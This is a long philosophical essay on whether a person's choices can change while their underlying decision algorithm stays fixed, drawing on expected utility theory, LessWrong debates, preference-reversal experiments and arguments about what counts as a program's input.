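# Reflective consistency of preferences: how beliefs and feelings can change while the decision algorithm stays the same

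## What can change when a person's choices change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory treats those wants as fixed, although people choose differently at different times in their lives. An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining its own way of deciding, it would approve of keeping it even though it could replace it. Whether a person could be reflectively consistent while their beliefs and feelings shift depends on what changes when their choices change.

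Someone who may have one of two lottery tickets does not care which until they learn that the left one has the winning number. Then they want that one. Someone else abhors cruelty, takes a drug, and afterwards wants to be cruel. Both people now choose differently, but only the second seems to want something fundamentally different. The first always wanted a winning ticket and has only learned which one it is. The drug taught the second person nothing about cruelty, and it is hard to name anything they wanted all along that would explain the new choice.

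### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks one thing above another. Here, those things are possible outcomes. Decision theorists usually assume that the ranking is complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or ranks them equally) and transitive (an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Real people break both rules at times. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, so a trader can repeat the cycle until that person has no money left.

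A ranking that obeys both rules can ordinarily be represented by a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 would work as well as 1, 2, 300. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure strength of preference. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

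The modern utility function only records how a person ranks outcomes, whereas earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. A person can rank an outcome high without expecting to enjoy it, so a change in how they feel is not automatically a change in their utility function.

Behaviourists and mentalists also disagree about what a preference is. On the behaviourist view, long popular in economics, talk of preferences just summarises patterns of choice. On the mentalist view, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. Distinguishing the ticket case from the drug case requires something like the mentalist view, because in both cases a record of choices shows only that the person chose one option before and the other after.

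### Expected utility

Few choices lead to a certain outcome, so the theory also needs probabilities, which here are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. *Preference Change* (2023), a short survey of the field by the philosophers David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, gives the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. The student assigns a probability of 0.4 to the university being disposed to accept them. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and failing has −10, and staying at home has 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which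 is higher than 0, so the student should apply.

Two changes to these numbers, made here for illustration, would each keep the student at home.

| | P(accept) | U(effort, accepted) | U(effort, rejected) | EU of applying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.4 | 20 | −10 | 2 | Apply |
| After bad news about the odds | 0.3 | 20 | −10 | −1 | Stay home |
| After a place loses some of its appeal | 0.4 | 10 | −10 | −2 | Stay home |

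The bad news changes the decision because applying is worthwhile only while the probability of acceptance is above one third. Someone who saw only that the student had stopped applying could not tell whether the second or the third row described what had happened.

### Conditioning

The move from the first row to the second is a change of belief, and there is a standard rule for such changes. It starts from conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* has the usual definition:

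P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided P(E) > 0

Conditioning is the rule that a person who learns E and nothing more should adopt their earlier conditional probability P(A | E) as their new probability for each claim A.

Strohmaier and Messerli's version of the lottery case illustrates the rule. The chooser has seen the number 12345 on the left-hand ticket. Before the draw, the probability that this ticket wins is 0.001 per cent. The probability that it wins given that 12345 comes up is 99.999 per cent, because the chooser may have misread the number. When the chooser hears that 12345 has come up, the second figure replaces the first. The utility of winning stays at 100 and that of losing at 0, but the expected utility of taking the left-hand ticket rises from 0.001 to 99.999. The expected utility of taking the other ticket, which was also 0.001 before the draw, falls almost to 0.

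Richard Jeffrey modeled preference change this way in 1977. A person already has preferences conditional on some proposition E being true, and when they come to accept E, those become their actual preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires the values assigned to fully described possible worlds to stay the same. Learning only moves probability from some worlds to others. Such a person could therefore have written down in advance how each piece of news would change their choices.

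### Derived and fundamental preferences

The wish for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference, meaning that it follows from another preference (for winning over losing) together with a belief about the ticket. A fundamental preference does not depend on another preference and a belief in this way. A derived preference can be mistaken if the belief behind it is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and decision theory, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, though he would deny it if asked.

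Beliefs can support a derived preference in more than one way. People prefer fluoride toothpaste because they think fluoride makes healthy teeth more likely, and they would drop the preference if they stopped believing this. The appeal of winning a trip to Florida depends on the weather forecast because the weather affects what the trip would be like, even though winning the trip doesn't affect the weather.

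Strohmaier and Messerli offer two readings of what it means for one preference to rest on another. On the first, some mental states determine others without causing them over time. For example, a preference for winning, plus the belief that this ticket wins, already amounts to a preference for this ticket. On the second, some preferences justify others, and a fundamental preference is where a person stops when someone keeps asking them why. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that both readings pick out the same preferences in a well-functioning mind, which they call an optimistic assumption.

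People differ in which of their preferences are fundamental. One believer fundamentally wants to do good, and obeys God because she thinks God commands what is good. Another fundamentally wants to obey God, and does good because he thinks God commands it. They may behave identically for years, but if both came to believe that God had commanded something bad, only the first would have a reason to disobey. A preference can also be fundamental and rest on a belief about its effects, as when a citizen prefers democracy both for its own sake and because he thinks it reduces corruption.

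Some philosophers doubt that there are any fundamental preferences. Richard Bradley points out that even a taste for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that people would not want wealth or good looks if these made others envious enough to kill them. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of reasons has to end somewhere, because a finite brain cannot store an infinite series of preferences, and a circle of preferences that justify one another is no better than a circular argument. For example, someone may simply like the smell of old books more than that of Chanel No. 5. Happy childhood reading might explain how the liking arose without being the person's reason for it. If preferences are mental states and reasons cannot run in circles, the argument seems to show that some preferences are fundamental, but it does not show that they stay the same.

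The same authors think that fundamental preferences do change, and one of their examples shows that learning something can lead to a change that is not derived. An outgoing person receives a letter saying that someone they love has died, and loses all taste for company. The news gives them no reason to think that parties are less fun, or offer less of whatever else they used to want from them. It acts on them as a cause, much as the drug does in the case of cruelty. To tell whether a change is derived, one therefore has to ask whether the new choice follows from the old preferences plus the new belief, and not only whether the person learned something first.

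The student in the table raises the same difficulty. In the third row, the utility of getting a place fell from 20 to 10, which may not be a change in what the student fundamentally wants, even though it looks like one. If the student valued the place only as a route into medicine and has just learned that the course does not lead there, the fall is derived, and a fuller description of the outcomes would show this. A large part of the disagreement about whether fundamental preferences ever change is about how far such redescription can go.

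### The thesis

Economists have often assumed that most changes in people's choices can be explained without a change in their preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining any differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists stopped discussing preference change largely because of that paper.

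A second source is a set of discussions in 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and artificial intelligence, about how an ideally rational agent would behave, including one that could rewrite itself. Psy-Kosh's *How Not to be Stupid* (2009) explained preference rankings to beginners, and a reader objected in the comments that people's preferences are less orderly. The reader's example was someone too timid for roller coasters who prefers the teacup ride and is content with it, but would have preferred the roller coaster if they had once been made to try it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as a single input and returns a decision, so a new experience changes the input but does not change the program.

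Together, these ideas suggest that a person's choices can change a great deal while their fundamental preference stays the same. On this view, that preference is a decision algorithm, the procedure that takes in everything the person has observed, along with their present state, and produces a choice. The algorithm includes the person's utility function and a decision rule for picking an act given their beliefs and utilities, such as maximising expected utility.

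1. Beliefs and feelings are distinct from the algorithm that determines preference.
2. A fixed program processes the agent's observations.
3. A reflectively consistent agent keeps that program when its surroundings change.

The first part covers feelings as well as beliefs, so it goes well beyond the lottery case. Someone who holds it can say that the grieving person's algorithm takes grief as an input and always prescribed solitude for someone in that state. Strohmaier and Messerli would say that a fundamental preference has changed. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so a defender of the thesis needs to explain why the first is better and not just a way of making the thesis impossible to refute.

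The second part rules out overwriting the algorithm, which the drug seems to do. It is probably false as a claim about all people at all times, since drugs and brain injuries can apparently have this effect. It is more plausible as a claim about ordinary learning or about an ideal agent.

The third part does not follow from the other two. An agent might run one program all its life and wish it ran another, and an agent that fully approved of its program could still lose it to an accident. The best-known reason for an agent to want to keep its program is that it judges any proposed change, such as a pill that would alter its values, by its current values. This gives the agent a stronger reason to keep its goals than to keep its decision rule. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that agents who follow either of the two standard decision rules would, on a large class of problems,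 choose to imitate an agent with a different rule if given the option. If he is right, those agents are not reflectively consistent, even though the switch may leave their goals unchanged.

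## The underlying algorithm and the wants a person can report

When people say what they want, they report the preferences they are aware of, which often change. The first part of the thesis is that a decision algorithm underlies these reports and is distinct from the person's beliefs and feelings. Two LessWrong threads from 2009 contain early statements of this idea.

In the thread under *How Not to be Stupid*, a reader brought up the timid visitor who is content with the teacup ride. Psy-Kosh replied that a person's true preferences can be thought of as encoded in the algorithm their brain effectively carries out. That algorithm controls how the preferences people can see in themselves respond to new information and arguments. On this account, the visitor's liking for teacups is only what the algorithm has produced so far, and the algorithm already includes the rule that would change it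 to a liking for roller coasters after a ride on one.

Psy-Kosh also described the underlying preferences as the ones a person would not want to change, by a pill for example. These may not be the same as the algorithm that controls how a person's visible preferences change. If someone always ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last, that habit is part of the algorithm, but they might be glad to lose it. Psy-Kosh said that humans are somewhat irrational and that his theory was about how people should decide, so he would presumably call the habit a fault and not a preference. But then a person's true preferences are only part of the algorithm their brain carries out, and someone has to say which part.

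### Figuring a preference out

The other thread followed Wei Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which suggested that the probability of a possible world might represent how much a person cares about that world. If so, probabilities are partly a matter of values, and it matters whether people can argue about values. Wei Dai thought they could, although arguments about what to prefer are usually much weaker than arguments about rationality. Another commenter asked how this was possible, since reasoning about action seems to start from preferences. Wei Dai answered that he did not know what many of his preferences should be, and saw no way to find out except by listening to arguments.

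Vladimir Nesov, who joined the discussion, thought talk of changing preferences was a mistake and held that preference is not to be modified. In his view, a person never fully knows their own preference, and the task is to work out what that fixed preference implies. He compared arguments about values to proofs. Someone who thinks 91 is prime will change their answer on seeing that 7 × 13 = 91, although the number itself has not changed.

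Nesov's other comparison was with the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given computer program will ever stop.

1. A program's source code, together with its input, completely determines whether the program will stop or run for ever.
2. The owner can run the program for as long as they like without altering a line of the code.
3. While it is still running, they may be unable to tell whether it will stop in the next minute or never. Alan Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program.
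4. The owner may therefore never learn something that the code in their possession already settles, unless they happen to find a solution for that particular program.
5. If an algorithm determines a person's preference in the same way, that preference can be completely specified and unchanging even though the person never knows all of it.

Being surprised by one's own preference therefore does not show that the preference changed. A man who was always sure he would hate living in the country may move there and find that he wants to stay. He could have been wrong for years about what his algorithm would produce in those surroundings. He could also have changed, and the analogy gives no reason to think he did not.

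The analogy also needs a qualification. Powell (2009), in a mailing-list message titled *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, reported a proof that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer could in principle find out whether the machine will halt by waiting for it to stop or repeat a state. The wait may be too long to be practical, because a memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states (about 2 × 10^90), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

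Brains are also finite, so Turing's theorem does not strictly show that people can't know their own preferences. A weaker form of Nesov's point still holds, because a person has neither the time nor the spare memory to go through all their possible states. The weaker form is enough to support the claim about surprise.

### Whether there is anything to figure out

The halting analogy assumes that somebody has already written the program. Wei Dai objected that people, unlike ideally rational agents, do not have well-defined preferences, and that arguments can change the preferences they think they have. He thought it made little sense for people to imitate rational agents in the most direct way, which would be to stop listening to arguments and fill in the vague parts of their preferences at random or with indifference. He was not sure what people should do instead, but he expected arguments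 to be a large part of it.

An example from the thread under *How Not to be Stupid* shows the kind of vagueness he may have had in mind. Many people have never asked themselves whether they prefer coffee or tea, but they may still know that they would take a Starbucks espresso over a cup of Earl Grey, and either of those over diner coffee that always tastes of soap. Nesov's view implies that the general question has an answer they have not worked out. On Wei Dai's view, it may have no answer until they think about it, and the answer may depend on what they happen to think of.

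In reply, Nesov conceded that people who would arrive at different preferences depending on which arguments they heard are deciding badly by the standard of their original preference. But refusing to listen may be a worse choice, because it leaves them ignorant of what they want. Nesov therefore described a trade-off. Responding irrationally to arguments changes people's preference, which is bad by the standard of the original. But it also helps them understand some preference close to the original more clearly, and so make better decisions.

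This makes "preference is not to be modified" an instruction rather than a description of what happens to people. The instruction presupposes that people have an original preference definite enough for another to be close to it. Wei Dai doubts that they do, and the trade-off doesn't show it. One participant in the thread said that arguments had not changed their preferences in twenty years, which could mean that their preferences are settled or that they are hard to persuade.

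Another objection, from the person Nesov was arguing with, was that humans have no separate set of preferences to modify. An engineer could design an agent whose preferences are separate from its memory and planning, and it would then make sense to ask how the agent would behave if it knew the same things but had different preferences. In humans, the objector said, every part of the mind influences every other. Hunger, tiredness or a pleasant memory of the night before can affect what someone concludes in a discussion of morality. The objector suggested that people should talk of modifying their minds instead.

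A defender of the thesis can reply that an algorithm can be fixed without being a separate part of the brain. In some old software, every part depends on every other, yet the program still runs exactly as written. Human preferences might likewise be fixed even if they are so tangled up with everything else that nobody can point to where they are in the brain.

This reply counts too many influences as part of a person's fundamental preference. Someone might condemn a petty theft before lunch and excuse it afterwards. If their fundamental preference includes everything that goes into the verdict, then they fundamentally prefer to be harsher on thieves when hungry. Few people would accept that description of themselves. Most would say that hunger had interfered with their judgement, which is some evidence of a more stable standard that they use to criticise their own verdicts. It is weak evidence,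 because people also reflect while hungry or tired, and might endorse a different standard after a good night's sleep.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have tested whether people have preferences ready to report. From the late 1960s, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed that the preference someone expresses often depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a 1999 experiment in which Fischer and colleagues asked college students to imagine job offers that differed only in salary and holidays.

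| | Salary | Vacation days |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 |
| Job C | the student fills this in | 5 |

The students first chose between job A and job B. Later, after some distractions, they saw job A next to job C and wrote down the salary for job C that would make the two equally attractive. Jobs B and C have the same holidays, so this salary also shows whether a student prefers A or B. Job B pays $36,500, so a student who wrote a higher figure needs more than that to make up for the lost holidays and should prefer job A.

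Most of the students chose job B and then wrote a figure that implied a preference for job A. Suppose a student wrote $40,000. At that figure, ten days of holiday are worth $8,500 a year, but the student had just given up ten days for $5,000. Kim notes that researchers have found such reversals with many kinds of choices and ways of asking, in real betting as well as in laboratories. Fischer and colleagues took this as support for the view that people construct preferences as they need them.

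A defender of the fixed algorithm can easily answer that the wording of the question is part of the input. The same algorithm yields job B when someone asks the student to choose, and a figure that favours job A when someone asks for a matching salary. But then the student no longer has any preference between the two jobs as such, only a disposition to give different answers to different questions. According to work by Cubitt, Munro and Starmer that Kim cites, for some reversals no rule of choice that ignores the context can represent what people say.

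It seems better to distinguish the correct answer from the answer given. If someone adds up a column of figures twice and gets two different totals, at least one is wrong, because the column has only one sum. Likewise, the student may have a preference between the jobs and have misreported it at least once. If people can recognise some of their own answers as errors, it would be odd to define their preferences so that every answer is correct.

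Some apparent contradictions also come from questions that leave too much out. A commenter under *How Not to be Stupid* objected that he might prefer Italian food and still choose the Mexican restaurant because of what his friends wanted. Another commenter pointed out that he could rank Italian with friends above Mexican with friends, and both above Italian alone. The contradiction disappears once the outcomes include who he eats with. Adding detail to the outcomes does not resolve the contradiction in the job offers, because the students were to imagine jobs that differed only in salary and holidays.

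Sceptics can accept that people make mistakes and still deny that there was a correct answer in every case. The price of a share moves up and down all day, and it isn't obvious that the trades are imperfect measurements of some ideal price. Experiments could help show whether the students' answers are more like share prices or answers to a sum. An experimenter could show the students both of their answers and ask which one they want to withdraw. If each student withdrew the same answer every time they were asked, and kept to the other however it was worded, that would suggest that they had a preference and had misreported it. If they withdrew whichever answer the experimenter criticised, the comparison with a sum would be wrong.

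Kim concludes from the experiments that if people construct their preferences for each decision, a theory of rationality must cover how to construct them well, as well as whether they are coherent. Decision theorists usually treat rationality about means and ends as having coherent beliefs and desires, and they assume that people bring the same beliefs and desires to every decision. Without that assumption, preferences that are coherent within one decision may conflict with those in the next. For example, a person might prefer seafood to steak when planning a holiday and steak to seafood when ordering lunch.

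Kim argues that a rational person's preferences need not fit together across all possible decisions, because meeting that standard would require people to judge complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle, which no human can grasp. It would be like asking someone to rank dog alarms that are too high-pitched for humans to hear, and insisting that the ranking be transitive. Kim instead demands coherence only relative to particular goals and treats rationality as a matter of degree.

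This is awkward for Psy-Kosh, who said in the 2009 thread that he meant preferences over total states, such as a whole universe in which he chooses Mexican food and his friends want it too. He could reply that an algorithm can settle cases its owner has never considered, just as a pocket calculator determines the sum of two numbers that nobody will ever type in. But a calculator accepts only so many digits, and it contains no hidden answer for longer numbers. The same may be true of a brain when a description of the world is too long for it to take in. One could ask instead what the person would prefer with more memory and more time to think, but that question is about a larger mind than theirs, and different ways of enlarging a mind may lead to different answers.

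### Preference as an interpretation

A person's answer about what they want can be incorrect only if something determines the correct answer. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Stuart Armstrong denies that the facts about the person are enough to determine it. He argues that preferences are an interpretation that others choose to place on an agent for some purpose, rather than a fact about the agent.

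Armstrong starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for predictions such as who will win a game of Go against the program AlphaZero. Armstrong's "preference stance" is instead meant for finding out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. It also allows that people may be bad at getting what they want, which makes their wants hard to infer, because the same behaviour fits very different combinations of wants and competence.

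For example, the student deciding whether to apply to a university applied because applying had an expected utility of 2 and staying at home had 0. If the sign of every utility is reversed, applying has −2 and staying at home still has 0, so a student who picks the option with the lowest expected utility also applies. In general, the act with the highest expected utility under a function U is the act with the lowest under −U. An observer therefore cannot tell from the student's choices whether the student is a competent person who wants a place or a perfectly incompetent one who wants to avoid it.

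Armstrong relies on an earlier result that choosing the simplest description does not reliably identify the right one. He says people seem to agree about one another's wants because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. They apply it without noticing, so their interpretation feels like a fact. He adds that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

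Veedrac, whose comment had prompted the post, replied by comparing preferences to temperature. Many scales can represent temperature, including scales on which hotter things get lower numbers, but it is still a fact that some things are hotter than others. Similarly, many utility functions might fit one person, but it would still be a fact that this person prefers a happy and meaningful life to a life of pure agony. Armstrong still denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in human beings. He thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which their own empathy and self-reflection can help to define. Veedrac then asked whether he would say the same of an observer who completely understood conscious experience.

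Veedrac seems to be right about agony. An observer who knew what agony was like would have a reason, apart from the person's choices, to reject the description in which the person wants it. It is less clear that this helps with ordinary choices. Perhaps no experience settles whether a student values ten days of holiday at $5,000 or $8,500, and Armstrong's view is harder to dismiss on such questions.

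His argument leaves the decision algorithm untouched. Two observers can agree on what a person would choose given every possible input and still disagree about how to divide the algorithm into a utility function and a decision rule. *Secrets of the eliminati*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar point with a robot that seems to have the goal of minimising blue, although nothing in its program looks like a goal. The goal appears only when someone generalises roughly from the robot's behaviour in a limited range of cases. According to the post, philosophers disagree about whether humans are like this. Reductionists hope to trace goals and preferences to particular neurons, while eliminativists think they can be found only by describing people at a high level of abstraction.

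The robot has an algorithm, so having an algorithm is not the same as wanting something. Defenders of the thesis can identify a person's fundamental preference with the whole algorithm. The preference is then a matter of fact, but it includes every bias and every effect of hunger. Alternatively, they can exclude mistakes, which are decisions that fail to serve the person's utilities. They would then need to separate the utilities from the rest of the algorithm, and Armstrong says this division is partly up to the interpreter.

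### One preference or two

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her savings to her children or to a charity, and her choice depends on which argument she hears first. If she hears the case for family first, the case for charity fails to move her, and she chooses her children. If she hears the case for charity first, she chooses the charity. Either she has one preference and misjudged it in at least one of those situations, or the arguments gave her a preference she did not have before.

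If she only learned facts, and revised her beliefs by conditioning, the order in which she learned them would make no difference. Her probability for any claim A would be P(A | E and F) whether she learned E or F first. (The order could matter if it told her something, for example that her lawyer had left one of the cases until last because he thought it weaker.) But arguments often contain no new facts, and the standard theory barely covers them, because it assumes that an agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. Her two answers might therefore come from a single line of thought that she stopped at different points.

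More reflection would help to tell whether the woman had one preference that she knew imperfectly. Each version of her could read a full account of how the other had reasoned. If both then settled on the same answer and agreed about where one of them had gone wrong, this would be good evidence that she did. Agreement on the answer alone would be weaker evidence, since a persistent enough salesman could persuade both of them to accept it. The evidence would be stronger if they identified the mistake by standards that she had accepted before hearing either case.

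If instead each version followed the other's reasoning, found nothing wrong with it and kept her own answer, it would be hard to argue that one preference lay behind both answers. Either the arguments had given her two different preferences, or her original preference did not cover the question. For the test to mean anything, Nesov would have to say beforehand how much reflection would be enough. Otherwise, he could say after any amount of thought that she had not thought for long enough, since a program that has not stopped yet may still stop.

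Researchers can't run this test on one person, because nobody can hear the same argument for the first time twice. They can divide a group at random and give each half a different order, but this only shows whether order matters on average, not what any individual would have said in the other half. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study experiments that elicit the same people's preferences in advance and again later. A person who reverses their choice may have done so only because they learned something in between.

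A defender could still call the two orders different inputs to one algorithm, but no experiment could count against that. Nesov makes a stronger claim, that people have a fixed preference to figure out. If he is right, and the woman reaches opposite conclusions about what she wants from the same facts, at least one conclusion is wrong and there should be a mistake for her to find.

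## Observations as input to a fixed program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* formalizes the second part of the thesis, that a fixed program processes whatever an agent observes. Wei Dai describes an agent whose source code, S, takes a string of bits, X, containing its memories and sensory data, and returns a string, Y, as its decision. Experience can change X and Y but not S.

The code of Wei Dai's S includes a list of programs, each representing a way the universe might be, and the agent's preferences, expressed as a utility function over the ways those programs could run. When S receives an input X, it finds where those programs would run S on X. It then estimates what would follow from each possible output and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

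Beliefs are harder to identify, because this agent never explicitly revises a probability. If its output on X makes no difference to some possible universe, S can ignore that universe without setting its probability to zero. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program must give a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Its input is the list of colours so far. The best fixed function from lists to predictions divides the number of red balls left by the total number left, so the program returns 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A single unchanging function gives all three answers, though to an observer the program would seem to be learning about the urn and conditioning on every draw.

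A commenter under Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) argued that an agent's prior distribution over states of the world is clearly part of the agent, not an input from outside. If so, these starting probabilities belong to its program, and the thesis's distinction between beliefs and the algorithm applies only to beliefs the agent has acquired through observation.

### One conditional choice

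Nesov went further than Wei Dai and removed the input. In his post, the agent and the world it affects are both constant programs, which take no input, so their code alone determines what they return. Nesov argues that the agent still has something to decide, because it does not know what the world program will return and its own decision helps determine this. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if I return this, the world program returns that", then acts on the one with the best result. Only one possible decision will turn out to be the actual one, but the agent can't tell which until it has decided.

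In the comments, someone objected that an agent will choose differently after different sensory experiences. Nesov replied that one can see such an agent as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice". The agent chooses a policy, a plan that specifies an act for every possible course of observations. It chooses the policy without regard to what it observes, and the observations then determine which branch it carries out. Nesov also suggested treating observations as constructing new agents with the same preference out of existing ones.

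Nesov did not think that observation could teach a formal agent anything new about its preference. That preference is a fixed definition of utility, which he first expressed as a program and later, more generally, as a set of logical axioms. If the agent sees a fire, it learns which branch of its plan applies, but the definition it used to rank the plans does not change. Observations may also affect which plans it prepares first. Nesov made an exception for logical uncertainty, since the agent may still have to work out what the definition implies.

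He made another exception for humans who don't know what they want. People cannot read their own source code, so they have to learn about it partly by watching themselves. The man who expected to hate the country, for example, got evidence about his preference by living there. Even if Nesov is right about formal agents, a person may learn from the same experience both about the world and about what they wanted all along.

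### A report on a district

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move to a district that she thinks is safe with probability 0.5. Living there is worth +10 to her if it is safe and −10 if it is not, and staying away is worth 0. She will first read a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the district is safe or not.

The report will be good if the district is safe and the report is right, or if the district is unsafe and the report is wrong:

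P(good report) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

P(safe | good report) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

EU(live there | good report) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6

After a bad report, the probability that the district is safe is 0.2, and living there is worth −6. The reports are equally likely. She has four possible policies.

| Policy | Value after a good report | Value after a bad report | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
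| Live there whatever the report | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Live there only after a good report | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Live there only after a bad report | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Stay away whatever the report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should therefore move in if the report is good and stay away if it is bad. Her utilities, starting probabilities and rule for choosing are the same in both cases.

She could also wait for the report, condition on it and only then choose an act. She would end up doing the same thing, because the expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation x:

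EU(policy) = Σ P(x) × EU(the act named for x | x)

She can maximize each term without affecting the others. This would fail if the act she planned for one report affected what happened after the other, as it does in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about a predictor. In that puzzle, Wei Dai's approach, now known as updateless decision theory, recommends keeping to the best policy.

Statisticians had long thought about observation in this way. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, proposed treating the choice of a policy as a single decision. In his example, a shopper can buy up to three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Without more information, the best choice is one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. If the shopper can first make an observation with five possible results, such as tasting a few grapes, there are 4^5 = 1,024 policies. The best policy is to buy 0, 1,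 1, 2 or 3 pounds, depending on the result, and its expected utility is about 1.26. The observation is worth the difference, about 0.26. By the same reasoning, the report on the district is worth 3 to the woman, since without it she could do no better than 0.

Savage nevertheless called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand that people settle one policy for their whole lives, since they could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He thought they had to work with small, artificially simple problems, but he could not give exact rules for choosing them. *Making decisions in large worlds* concludes that a general account of rational decisions under uncertainty has to go beyond Bayesian decision theory, which covers only cases where people can feasibly consider every contingency before they act.

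A fixed program does not need every branch written out, because it can compute an answer when the input arrives, as the program for the urn does. Cases are harder when a person has no rule for them. Suppose the report says that the district is safe because a gang keeps order there. The woman's +10 and −10 do not determine how much she values living under a gang. She may have a preference that covers this but not have worked it out yet, or she may have to make one up.

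### The triviality objection

The thesis is supposed to distinguish the woman who reads a report from the person who abhors cruelty until they take a drug. Let A be the program that the second person ran before taking the drug, and B the program they ran afterwards. Now define a third program, C, whose extra input d records whether the drug is in their blood:

C(X, d) = A(X) if d = 0, and B(X) if d = 1

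One can now say that this person ran C all along and that the drug changed only the input. The same description works for a brain injury, and even for two different people who take turns in a chair, if d records who is sitting in it. More generally, one can describe any system that changes lawfully by treating the laws as the program and everything else as the input. If we allow this, the claim that a fixed program processes an agent's observations is true of every such system.

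The trick can also hide a change in what the woman wants. Suppose her program reads the value of living in a safe district, u, as an extra input. After a good report, moving in is worth 0.8u − 2. At u = 10 this is +6 and she moves in, but at u = 2 it is −0.4 and she stays away. If u fell because she came to care less about living in a safe district, a defender could say that her program had not changed and had only read a different number.

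Computer science has no general rule against such redescriptions. Davis (2013), in *Universality Is Ubiquitous*, writes that before Alan Turing, people supposed that the machine, the program and the data were entirely separate. Turing designed a universal machine that could imitate any other machine from a description on its tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, one region of the tape holds the other machine's program and another records its successive states. Both are strings of letters, which the universal machine copies, compares and erases in the same way. The imitated machine's program is therefore data for the universal machine. Davis concludes that the separation is an illusion, and notes that every program is data to the compiler that translates it.

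One can also turn an input into part of a program, because any program with two inputs can be mechanically rewritten with the first input built in. Building u = 10 into the program that reads u gives a program that chooses exactly as the woman's original program did. Two people can therefore describe the same woman differently. Someone who compares the versions with u = 10 and u = 2 built in will say that her program changed, while someone who watches the version that reads u will say that it didn't.

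The boundary between input and program is easier to draw for some agents than for others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. In the standard model, Alexei sends actions to his environment and receives observations and rewards from it. Nothing else reaches him, so it is clear what his input is. Emmy is part of the world she acts in and also has to worry about threats from within herself. People are like Emmy, since a drug or a blow to the head can change how they think without first passing through their senses as an observation.

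### Rocks and brains

Philosophers of mind have faced a more extreme form of the objection. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system that is open to its surroundings, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument:

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, so one can label its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7.
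2. Take a program that alternates between two states, A and B, so that it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
3. Count the rock as being in A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
4. The rock has now gone through the program's states in the right order, and someone could do the same for any other program of this kind.

*Does Every Physical System Compute?* points out that if matching a system's successive states to a program's states were enough, a piece of the Berlin Wall would be running Microsoft Word. Chalmers replied that the system must also be one that would make the right transitions in other circumstances, including transitions that never actually occur. Putnam's rock fails this test because, in slightly different weather, it might have gone from state s1 to a state other than s2. Chalmers admitted that this requirement is still too weak, because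 anything with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set would meet it for every program of Putnam's kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, he therefore also required the program's separate components to correspond to separate components of the physical system.

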